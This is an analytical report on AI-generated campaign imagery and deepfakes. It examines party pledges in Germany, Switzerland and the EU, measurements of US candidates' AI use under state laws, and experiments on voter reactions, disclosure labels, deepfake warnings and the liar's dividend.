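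Another clause requires each party to be recognisable as the sender of its messages, through its logo or account, and forbids fake accounts. The signatories therefore had to publish openly, and they also accepted limits on what they could publish. Few of the rules in the earlier cases were so clearly written for named publishers.

A party that suspected a breach was supposed to raise it with the other party's management, and the two sides would clear it up. One phone call between party managers could get a video deleted within an hour, without drawing more attention to it. But the agreement set no deadline and did not require anyone to publish the result. Voters, researchers and politicians from parties outside the agreement had no way to complain.

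The signatories deliberately excluded the AfD. They presented the agreement as one among democratic parties and, in its opening paragraphs, ruled out any cooperation with the AfD. In their code for the 2024 European election, SPD (2024), they had taken the same position and cited reports that AfD politicians were planning deportations.

It is not known whether the AfD would have signed if asked, but it had a lot to give up. *The use of generative AI by the German Far Right* (2025), by the extremism research group ISD, counted 883 posts with AI-generated content from German far-right accounts since April 2023. It identified the AfD as a key source, with more than 50 such posts in October 2024 alone.

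The Bundestag's research service found that general rules, such as those on personality rights and data protection, applied to parties' posts during the campaign, but that no code dealt specifically with how parties communicate on social media.

### What the parties then posted

The best evidence comes from *Party Equalization or Normalization Through Visual Generative AI* (Kruschinski and Votta, 2026). The study covers 68,994 unpaid posts that 37 parties published on Facebook and Instagram in the four weeks before the vote on 23 February 2025. The posts came from more than 5,000 accounts, including those of candidates and local branches. Software scored each picture for signs of AI, and trained coders checked every picture that scored above a low threshold. They then looked for any disclosure of AI in the picture, the accompanying text or a label added by the platform.

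| Accounts | Posts | Posts with AI visuals | AI posts with any disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major parties except the AfD | 59,872 | 267 (0.4%) | 36.7% |
| AfD | 7,146 | 497 (7.0%) | 4.0% |
| Minor parties | 1,976 | 181 (9.2%) | 4.4% |

The first group consists of the six signatories and two other parties, the BSW and the Free Voters. Those two parties published at most 40 of the group's 267 AI posts. About 169 of the group's posts had no disclosure of any kind, so at least about 129 undisclosed posts must have come from signatories' accounts, in apparent breach of the agreement. The signatories disclosed AI much more often than the AfD did, but still left most of their AI posts unlabelled.

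The parties may have done even less labelling than these figures suggest. Kruschinski and Votta counted labels that Facebook or Instagram had added, although the parties had promised to label the material themselves. The coders could also use a label as evidence that a picture was AI-generated, which made labelled AI images easier to identify than unlabelled ones. The software missed roughly 18% of AI images in a test, so the totals for AI images are probably too low for every party.

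Kruschinski and Votta interpret the difference in labelling as a sign that the agreement constrained the parties that signed it. That is plausible, but they cannot tell from their data whether signing changed how those parties behaved or whether they would have behaved that way anyway. The BSW refused to sign and published only one AI post out of 692, so a party could mostly avoid AI content without a pledge. The AfD was already posting many AI images before the agreement existed.

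The study also does not test whether parties followed the deepfake clause. About a quarter of the AI posts from major parties other than the AfD showed national politicians, but the coders did not record whether any of these politicians were shown saying things they had never said.

*A new face of political advertising?* (Geise, Luther and colleagues, 2025) covers only the main Instagram accounts of the larger parties and their youth wings in the last six weeks of the campaign. The study's sample included 68 images identified as AI-generated, none of them labelled. The AfD posted 39 of these, close to half of its output. Its main account therefore relied on AI images far more than its branches did, which explains why Kruschinski and Votta's figure is only 7%.

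The CSU posted eight unlabelled AI images on its main account within weeks of signing the agreement. The SPD's youth wing posted 13, including one with a promise of punctual public transport everywhere. The agreement doesn't mention youth organisations, so the SPD could argue that it was not responsible for its youth wing's posts.

A signatory could also have denied using AI. Geise and colleagues tried two commercial detection tools, found that they contradicted each other and the human coders, and relied on the coders. A party manager who received a complaint could have asked the designer whether AI was used, but nothing required the manager to tell anyone else the answer.

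Kruschinski and Votta found that 81% of the AfD's AI visuals looked realistic and 69% had a negative tone, compared with 39% for the other major parties. One image on the AfD's main account showed two copies of Friedrich Merz, the CDU's candidate for chancellor, with the claim that the CDU was financing terror against itself. The image contained no invented quotation, so a signatory could have posted a similar one with a label without breaching the deepfake clause.

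Monitors of other platforms reported similar results. CeMAS, a German centre that studies extremism and conspiracy theories, found AI-generated elements in 6.5% of the AfD images it examined on X, and these images were rarely labelled. VSquare, an investigative journalism outlet, described a campaign video without a disclaimer and noted that the AfD's candidate for chancellor, Alice Weidel, also used AI videos.

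None of this had a prescribed consequence, because the AfD had broken no promise and the signatories had agreed on no sanctions. It is unclear whether any party manager complained to another about the unlabelled images. The AfD doubled its share of the vote and came second, which suggests that the images did it little harm but does not show that they helped.

### The Swiss code of 2023

Swiss parties had already made a simpler and in one respect stricter pledge before their federal election of October 2023. In GRÜNE's *KI-Kodex* (2023), the Greens, the Green Liberals, the Social Democrats, the Centre and the Evangelical People's Party promised to declare the use of AI in campaign images and sound. They also promised not to use AI-generated images or sound in negative campaigns, even if the material was honest and labelled.

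The liberal FDP had a reason to avoid that second promise. In July it had launched what The Swiss Times' *Federal elections 2023* (2023) called the first AI-generated poster campaign by a Swiss party, with a fictitious photograph of climate activists blocking an ambulance. In September its board adopted its own pledge, FDP.Die Liberalen's *Einsatz der Künstlichen Intelligenz in der politischen Kommunikation* (2023), which promised to declare AI but ruled out only audiovisual material meant to deceive the public by attributing false facts or statements to politicians. The FDP could therefore have reused the ambulance poster with a declaration, whereas the five other parties could hardly have used a similar image.

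The Swiss People's Party (SVP), the largest in parliament, made no pledge. It objected that it was difficult to determine what counts as a negative campaign and who would monitor the rule, according to The Swiss Times' *Rules for Interacting with Artificial Intelligence by Political Parties* (2023). The SVP had an interest in staying free to attack, but it was right on both points, because the code does not define a negative campaign and the signatories appointed nobody to decide. The code binds only the national parties, whose secretariats only had to tell their cantonal branches and candidates about it.

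Shortly before the vote, Andreas Glarner, an SVP member of parliament, posted a deepfake in which the Green politician Sibel Arslan appeared to recommend voting for the SVP. A court in Basel ordered him to take it down. Arslan's party had signed the code, but it gave her no claim against Glarner because the SVP had not signed.

### The European code of 2024

The code of conduct for the European Parliament elections of June 2024 was meant to include all parties. European political parties, which are federations of national ones, negotiated it with the European Commission and International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. International IDEA's *Code of Conduct for the 2024 European Parliament Elections* (2024) allowed signatories to use AI-generated content only if they labelled it clearly. They also agreed not to make deceptive content that altered or faked candidates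 or officials, with or without AI. The code applied to unpaid posts as well as advertisements.

The code also had stronger enforcement terms than the German agreement. Signatories had to remove violating content without delay, cooperate with independent observers and hold a review after the election. But the code was voluntary, and it did not create a body that could rule on complaints.

International IDEA lists ten European parties as signatories of the code, including Identity and Democracy (ID), the far-right federation to which France's Rassemblement National and Italy's Lega belonged. Press coverage of the signing on 9 April conflicts with that list. The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) reported that ID had announced it would not adhere to the code, and Agence Europe's *Code of conduct for elections* (2024) named seven signatories, not including ID. ID may have signed later.

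DFRLab, a research group that investigates disinformation, found dozens of AI-generated images, only one of them labelled, in ID's posts since autumn 2023 (*Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections*, 2024). The images showed migrants "invading" the EU, tractors at farmers' protests and unflattering versions of EU politicians.

DFRLab concluded that nearly all of these posts violated the code, but some were older than the code. ID published its video about migration in October 2023, six months before the code was signed. The posters that DFRLab says were published despite the code urged members of the European Parliament not to vote for the EU's migration pact. That vote took place on 10 April, a day after the signing ceremony, so the posters may also be older than the code. The stronger argument is that ID violated the code by leaving the images online,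 because signatories also had to remove violating content.

The code's larger weakness was that voters choose between national parties, and only seven of those signed, none of them French or Italian. On 22 May, Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister and leader of the Lega, posted an AI-generated image of a pregnant man that drew 612,000 views on X. An election monitoring group flagged his unlabelled AI images as a possible infringement, but the code only asked ID, the Lega's European party, to encourage its member parties to comply.

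A study by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that audits online platforms, shows that this encouragement achieved little in France. For *Artificial Elections*, Romano, Schueler and colleagues (2024) searched the official accounts of 38 French parties and coalitions between 1 May and 28 June 2024, which also covered most of a snap campaign for the national parliament. They found 51 posts with AI-generated images, of which 25 were distinct. Reconquête, a far-right party, published 33 of the posts, Les Patriotes nine and Rassemblement National seven. Les Patriotes, a small party that wants France to leave the EU, mostly reposted its supporters' images. Neither the parties nor the platforms had labelled any of the posts.

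Romano and colleagues treat this as disregard for the code. But no French party had signed it, so the findings are stronger evidence that the code did not cover the parties that mattered than that those parties broke a pledge.

AI Forensics repeated the exercise for the French municipal elections of March 2026. *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) reports that most AI-generated content from parties still had no label, even when the file contained an invisible watermark that a platform could read. It found the heaviest use on the right and far right, and named Renaissance, President Macron's party, alongside Reconquête. In 2024 AI Forensics had found no AI images on Renaissance's accounts.

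### Why a pledge holds or fails

A pledge without an enforcer depends on reciprocity and reputation. Each party holds back because it expects its rivals to do the same and knows they can retaliate if it doesn't. A party that breaks a written pledge also invites criticism from its opponents and the press. Both pressures work only if the party has something to lose, so a pledge should hold among parties that need one another's restraint and fail against a party that gains by refusing.

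The three cases support the prediction of failure. The other parties had already refused to cooperate with the AfD, so it had no restraint from them to lose. It also had something to gain, since Kruschinski and Votta found that AI posts drew about 34% more interactions than other posts, though the posts' topics may explain the difference. The SVP stayed out of the Swiss code and kept its freedom to attack. ID is the strongest evidence because it signed, according to International IDEA, but labelled hardly anything. Inviting a far-right party was therefore not enough to change what it published.

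The evidence that pledges hold among willing parties is weaker. The German signatories did not respond to the AfD by flooding their accounts with AI images, as they might have if they were simply reciprocating. But they also failed to label most of the few they published. It is hard to see what they gained from that, since an image promising punctual trains is no more persuasive without a label. The labels were probably missing because hundreds of people run the accounts and some of them did not know or care about the agreement.

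Renaissance's change between 2024 and 2026 fits the idea that parties become less restrained when their rivals show no restraint. Better and cheaper tools could equally explain it, and there was no national pledge that might have slowed it.

Concern for reputation can restrain politicians even without an agreement between parties. Geert Wilders apologised to Frans Timmermans although Wilders's party had made no pledge, and Jon Ossoff's campaign in Georgia renounced deepfakes on its own. A unilateral pledge does not depend on rivals keeping it, and a candidate can use the contrast with a rival in advertising, as Talarico did in Texas.

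### What a pledge can reach that a law cannot

Defenders of pledges can point out that much of the material in the earlier cases was probably lawful, including the Spanish People's Party's video. The German deepfake clause would have forbidden most or all of that video without a judge having to decide whether it was satire. A party can agree to give up speech that the state has no right to ban. Its pledge can also apply all year and use wording that a court would find far too vague for a criminal offence.

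International IDEA's *Codes of Conduct on the Rise* (2024) recommends voluntary codes to help parties rebuild trust in their campaigns, drawing on a 2021 Dutch code for online political advertising. A pledge can also take effect sooner than a law. The German parties promised to label AI content about 19 months before EU law began requiring labels on deepfakes in August 2026. The labelling promise has mattered less since then, but the pledge's ban on attributing invented words to people still goes beyond the law.

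Later agreements have widened the ban. The *Fairnessabkommen* (2025), which the Austrian liberal party NEOS published for the Vienna city election, forbids false, misleading or degrading AI-generated material. It covers edited pictures that could discredit an opponent, and faked actions as well as faked statements, so a deepfake of an arrest would clearly breach it.

Flüchtlingsrat Baden-Württemberg, a refugee advocacy group, drew up the *Fairness-Abkommen für den Landtagswahlkampf* (2025) for the state election of March 2026. The agreement concerns what parties say about migration. Signatories promised to oppose racism and antisemitism, and not to blame refugees for problems such as the housing shortage. The group committed to publishing the names of the parties that signed, and the text allows public criticism of breaches.

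This pledge matters for synthetic media because immigration was the most common subject of the AI posts that Kruschinski and Votta found. An AI image of an invented crowd of threatening migrants is not a deepfake of any real person, and labelling it as AI-generated does not change its message. The pledge covers the message, so it applies however the party made the picture. But people will disagree much more often about whether a post blames refugees for something than about whether a politician really said a sentence.

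The main objection to these pledges is that the parties most likely to publish deepfakes are the least likely to sign. Defenders can answer that a pledge still limits the parties that do sign and helps voters tell the parties apart. Both benefits depend on the signatories keeping their promise, and on somebody noticing when they break it.

### An arbiter, published findings and a penalty

The SVP asked who would monitor the Swiss code, and answering that question would be a good first step in improving such pledges. A named arbiter, perhaps a retired judge or a press council, could take complaints from anyone and rule within two days. Signatories could agree in advance to hand over the original files and say which tools they had used, which would settle disputes that detection software cannot. They could also list the accounts that the pledge covers, to avoid arguments over whether it includes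 those of youth wings.

Findings published during the campaign could damage a party's reputation while people can still change their vote. DFRLab's article came out two days after the European election, Geise and colleagues' study many months after the German election, and Kruschinski and Votta's 16 months after the German election. Faster monitoring looks feasible. The CampAIgn Tracker, which the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc (2025) described the day after the German vote, identifies AI-generated posts by German parties and checks whether they are properly labelled. If the signatories had named such a project as their monitor, it could have given newspapers a weekly count of each party's unlabelled posts during the campaign.

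A fixed penalty would remove the temptation to let a friendly party off. The most useful penalty would be a correction that the offending party must post from the same account and leave up until the vote, because it would reach many of the people who saw the fake. Each party could also deposit money before the campaign and forfeit part of it for every breach.

Each of these features makes signing less attractive. The FDP wrote its own narrower promise rather than sign the Swiss code, even though that code had no penalty, and a party that expects to use AI heavily would have more reason to avoid a code that could cost it money. A strict pledge among five or six parties would probably still be worth more than a loose one among ten. The German signatories already wanted to do very little with AI images, so they would have given up almost nothing by accepting an arbiter.

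## Evidence on whether voters, labels and laws change what politicians publish

A law, label or pledge is useful only if it leads politicians to publish less deceptive material or voters to believe less of what politicians publish. Individual cases cannot show whether this happens. Mike Collins lost his race in Georgia after publishing his deepfake of Jon Ossoff, while the AfD doubled its vote share in Germany, but both results have many more likely causes than deepfakes. Better evidence comes from a count of what thousands of American candidates published and from experiments on how voters react to deepfakes and AI labels.

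### What 12,977 American candidates published

For *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber of the University of Washington identified 12,977 candidates in US general elections between 2023 and 2025, for offices from mayor to US senator. They collected text and images from the campaigns' websites, X accounts and emails. Unlike the Purdue database, the study includes ordinary material that never made the news. But only about 7,100 of the candidates had material that the researchers could score.

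For text they used Pangram, a commercial detector that labels a passage as human, AI or mixed, and they counted mixed passages as AI. They relied on independent tests in which Pangram rarely mistook human writing for AI. It works best on passages of more than 100 words, so its results are less certain for posts on X, which are much shorter than web pages.

For images they used GPT-5.4-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, which they first tested on 340 pictures from an earlier study, half of them AI-generated. The model agreed with the earlier labels on 78.3% of the pictures. It missed about a third of the AI images (16.5% of all the pictures) and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the ordinary ones (5.2% of all the pictures).

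The detectors flagged 7.6% of 29,996 text samples and 6.1% of 104,562 images as AI-generated. The text figure is more reliable. Nobody knows how many of the flagged images really were AI. Gueorguieva and her co-authors consider the image figure conservative because, in testing, the detector missed more AI images than it wrongly flagged real ones. But half the test images were AI, while campaigns mostly post ordinary photographs. A tool that wrongly flagged a tenth of ordinary photographs would flag about 10% of a collection containing no AI. The detector flagged only 6.1% of the campaign images, so it must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of real photographs there than in the test.

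The researchers gave each campaign a score from 0, for no detectable AI, to 1, for nothing but AI. The average for state House candidates rose from 0.057 in 2024 to 0.076 in 2025. Incumbents scored about 20% lower than their challengers. Republicans scored only about 5% higher than Democrats but published most of the well-known American deepfakes, which suggests that the parties differ much more in what they use AI for than in how often they use it.

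Hardly anyone disclosed their use of AI. Two of the researchers checked 505 randomly chosen X posts with flagged images and found no disclosure by the candidate or by X in the picture or caption of any of them. Some of the pictures were probably ordinary photographs that needed no label, but even if only a fifth were AI-generated, about 100 AI images were posted without one. Across all the campaign websites, the researchers found only one notice that a site contained AI content.

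Spending records added little. Among the candidates whose material the researchers had collected, 129 had reported paying for AI tools, but the detectors found no AI in the material of 48% of them. Most had paid for help with phone calls, texting or transcription, and only four for tools that can make images or graphics.

### Did state laws make a difference?

Gueorguieva and her co-authors compared changes in AI use between states with and without a new deepfake law, because states differ in many other ways and AI use was rising everywhere. For example, if the average score rises from 0.05 to 0.07 in a state after it passes a law, and from 0.05 to 0.09 over the same period in states without a new law, the law is estimated to have reduced the growth in AI use by 0.02. This estimate is valid only if the first state would otherwise have followed the same trend as the others. Fourteen states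 changed their rules during the period, so they could be compared before and after the change.

| Candidates | Estimated difference in AI score under a state law | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All offices | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
| Federal | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

Only the federal interval excludes zero. The drop is small on a scale from 0 to 1, but the average House candidate scored 0.062 in 2024, so a real effect of that size would mean that the laws had cut AI use by about half. That is hard to believe, because almost nobody had enforced them. The federal data are also unsuited to a before-and-after comparison, because 870 of the 888 House candidates the researchers listed, and all the Senate candidates, stood in 2024. The estimate must therefore depend heavily on a few special elections.

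In a second calculation in the same paper, which modelled the scores of federal and state legislative candidates together, those in states with a labelling law instead scored about 6% higher than those in states without one, and those in states with a ban about 15% higher. Legislators may be more likely to pass such laws where campaigns already use a lot of AI. Gueorguieva and her co-authors do not claim that the laws caused any of these differences.

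The larger problem is that most of what the detectors flagged is probably legal everywhere, because it is not the realistic fakery that state laws mostly cover. For example, a candidate who asks a chatbot to draft her page on school funding raises her score without breaking any of those laws. The study did not examine what the flagged material showed, and it treated all website text in a state with a law as covered, even outside the law's pre-election window. It also collected no video, so Collins's video of Ossoff would not have been in the data even if he had published it during the 2024 campaign. The missing labels are therefore weak evidence of lawbreaking, and the lack of an overall effect does not show that the laws fail to deter deepfakes.

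### Do voters punish the party?

Voters might restrain politicians if the law does not. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024) reports three studies that tested this with more than 7,600 Americans between April and June 2024. In the first, 72% of those asked about deepfakes that attack an opponent said the practice worried them a lot, and 68% said campaigns should not do it.

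The third study tested whether that disapproval hurts a party. Its 4,451 participants were split about evenly among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some read that Democratic candidates were using AI to make videos of their opponents saying controversial things, others read the same about Republicans, and a control group read nothing. The text described the videos as "pure fiction". Everyone then rated both parties on a seven-point scale.

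Participants disapproved of deepfakes even when their own party made them. Democrats who read about Democratic deepfakes agreed 0.56 points more strongly than the control group that campaigns should not use AI, and Republicans who read about Republican deepfakes agreed 0.23 points more strongly. But their ratings of their own party barely changed. Democrats rated theirs 0.03 points lower and Republicans rated theirs 0.06 points higher, and neither change is distinguishable from zero. Independents did not rate either party lower.

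Only one of the twelve ratings fell by more than chance could easily explain. Republicans who read about Democratic deepfakes rated the Democrats 0.19 points lower, and they already had a poor opinion of them. In the second study, where all parties were blamed equally, people seemed to turn against the technology instead. After reading about deceptive videos, 38% wanted an immediate halt to developing and using powerful AI, compared with 29% of the control group.

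This is fairly good evidence about open publication, because the participants knew which party was responsible and that the videos were false. But they read a paragraph instead of watching a video, and they rated a whole party, which most Americans made up their minds about long ago. A named candidate might lose more than a party. The answers also date from mid-2024, before national party committees and the White House routinely published such videos, and voters may since have become angrier or gotten used to them.

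### Who pays for an AI label

In an experiment by Scott Brennen's team at New York University, participants rated candidates as less trustworthy and less appealing when the candidates' own ads carried an AI disclaimer. The ads they watched were for invented candidates, Brennen explained in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). The experiment had more than 1,000 participants, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*, which reposts a Washington Post report.

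The two results are compatible. Brennen's participants knew nothing about the candidates except what was in the ad, so a label could easily change their minds, whereas the people in Jungherr's experiment had firm views about Democrats and Republicans. A label therefore probably hurts little-known candidates most, and hurts a national committee least, because its supporters will vote for the party anyway.

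Later research suggests that voters react to the AI label more than to the deception. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reported that viewers became more sceptical of a labelled ad even if it contained no AI content. Consultants have an interest in that conclusion because they would have to apply the labels. But Gueorguieva and her co-authors cite an independent 2026 experiment by Matthew Dempsey, in which voters also saw candidates as less authentic and less trustworthy after reading that campaign material was made with AI.

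This gives campaigns a reason to hide their use of AI. A campaign loses some trust if it labels a harmless AI illustration and probably none if it says nothing, because hardly anybody checks. The same incentive may explain why the National Republican Senatorial Committee's label on its Talarico video was so faint. A barely legible label lets a committee say it disclosed the use of AI, though few viewers read it.

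Consultants seem to find AI ads more ethical when their use of AI is disclosed. According to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, only 20% of Republican consultants and 11% of Democratic ones thought it ethical to make an ad entirely with AI without telling the public. With disclosure, the figures were 68% and 56%.

A label may damage a message's sponsor without making the message less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read messages about public policy that carried an AI label, a label naming a human author or no label. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the AI label did not significantly change how much the messages shifted people's opinions. These messages were written arguments, which can be sound whoever wrote them. A label should matter more for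 a fake confession, because the confession is worthless as evidence once viewers know it is fake.

### Fakes that viewers know are fake

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether deepfakes still influence viewers who have been warned about them. In the first two experiments, Americans watched a 60-second video of an invented local official in a bar. Some saw a deepfake in which he confesses to taking a bribe, and others saw a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words. A third experiment, in Britain, used a video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video".

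In the first experiment, 75 people watched the fake confession after reading that warning. Of these, 52 said they thought it was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it.

The later experiments added real videos of an actor performing the same script. Some participants read a false warning that these videos were deepfakes. The second experiment also included a general warning that deepfakes exist. The table shows the share of viewers who judged the person guilty because of the video.

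| Video | No warning | General warning | "This is a deepfake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Influencer, real | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

Among people who saw the version with the noise, the figure was 10.4%. The specific warning helped, but about half the viewers still relied on a confession they had been told was fake.

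The groups were small, with 34 to 60 people each. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge the more basic problem that Carter was invented for the experiment, so some participants may have treated the video as part of the story, the way filmgoers accept that a fictional character is guilty. Participants also knew nothing else about him.

A larger study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), came seven months later, with two experiments in Britain of 1,250 people each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident and then watched a deepfake in which a witness names a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video was probably fake reduced belief in his guilt, but belief stayed well above the level among people who never saw the video. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness was a publicity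 seeker with fraud convictions. Even together, the warning and this information removed only about half of the video's effect.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike a story with a gap in it. Nobody else in the briefing could have been the driver, so participants kept the only suspect they had. If so, a deepfake should do the most damage when it fits a suspicion viewers already hold, and the least when it contradicts a politician's well-known record.

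The Spanish People's Party video is the closest real case, since it also showed invented confessions to offences that viewers had already heard about. Participants in these experiments read a plain warning before the video, so the party's faint label probably protected the people depicted less. But Clark and Lewandowsky used serious videos and doubted that people respond to satire in the same way, so their results do not show whether a parody does the same damage.

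*Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) found that labels helped people tell real statements by Joe Biden from deepfakes in which he made remarks such as "Sometimes you have to lie through your teeth to get elected." The experiments published in 2026 are consistent with this, because most of their participants also recognised a labelled fake. But they show that recognising a fake is not enough to make people disregard what the person appeared to say.

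It is therefore unclear whether a label hurts the sponsor of an attack more than its target. Brennen's participants rated the sponsor lower, and Clark and Lewandowsky's continued to blame the person depicted, but the two studies measured different outcomes on different scales. A campaign could reasonably expect to lose some trust and still damage its opponent.

### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes can also help a politician embarrassed by a genuine recording, because he can claim that the recording is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend". *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured it in five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022.

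Participants read about or watched a real embarrassing statement by one of four politicians, two from each party. Some then read a denial that the researchers had written for the politician, in which he claimed that nobody can tell what is true any more or, in another version, accused his opponents of inventing the story to damage him. The control group read no response.

Both denials raised support for the politician when the report was written. In the two experiments that also used video, support rose by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations, a small to medium effect by the standards of political psychology. In the first experiment, about 44% of the control group opposed the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who read a denial. Claiming the report was fake also won more support than apologizing. It did not reduce trust in the media, and in a further experiment a fact-check could eliminate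 the gain in support.

The denials mostly failed against video. In February 2021, neither claiming that nobody can tell what is true nor blaming opponents helped. In November 2022, the first still failed, but blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including the partisan mood just after the midterm elections and people's growing familiarity with deepfakes. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%.

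These results are now old for this subject, because in 2022 few people had seen an AI video that could pass for real footage, and it made sense to assume that a damaging video was genuine. In Clark and Lewandowsky's newer study, falsely telling viewers that the official's real confession was a deepfake cut the share who relied on it from 89.7% to 65.8%, though the same false warning had much less effect on the influencer's video. Both warnings appeared to come from the platform, and people would presumably trust them more than a denial from the accused.

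*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines social media responses to a denial by the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol. In July 2023 he said that a recording was an AI fake, arguing that samples of his voice were publicly available. Many of those who responded did not believe him. Some thought he was too unimportant for anyone to bother faking, and one told him that a fake would have been plausible if he had had "any real influence". The responses to one post cannot show how the wider public reacted, but they show that a denial can invite ridicule.

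False denials are common among disputed recordings. WITNESS (2026) reported that about a third of the cases analysed by its Deepfake Rapid Response Force, a group of experts who examine suspected fakes, were genuine recordings that somebody had wrongly called AI-generated. The share among all recordings is probably far lower, because the figure covers only cases that reached the experts.

No experiment has tested whether officials who openly publish deepfakes make such denials more believable, so any answer is an inference. The best reason to think they do comes from Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, in which a general warning that deepfakes exist lowered people's belief in the official's guilt, though it did not convince them that his real confession was fake. A government that regularly posts altered pictures gives the public the same reminder many times a month. When President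 Trump wrongly dismissed a video of a bag falling from a White House window as AI, people who had seen his own AI videos already knew how easy such a video would be to make.

But people may also be less likely to believe denials from a politician known for publishing fakes, in which case others would benefit instead. For example, a protester whom the White House photographs at an arrest can now more plausibly claim that a genuine picture is fake, because the White House altered an arrest picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong. Labels might limit the damage by showing which pictures are synthetic, but people who saw labels on some official fakes might wrongly assume that every unlabelled picture was real.

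Researchers could test this cheaply. They could show one group several of an official's synthetic posts and another group ordinary posts from the same account, then show both groups a real, damaging video of the official and his claim that it was AI. If the first group believed his claim more often, publishing synthetic posts openly would be giving him a liar's dividend.
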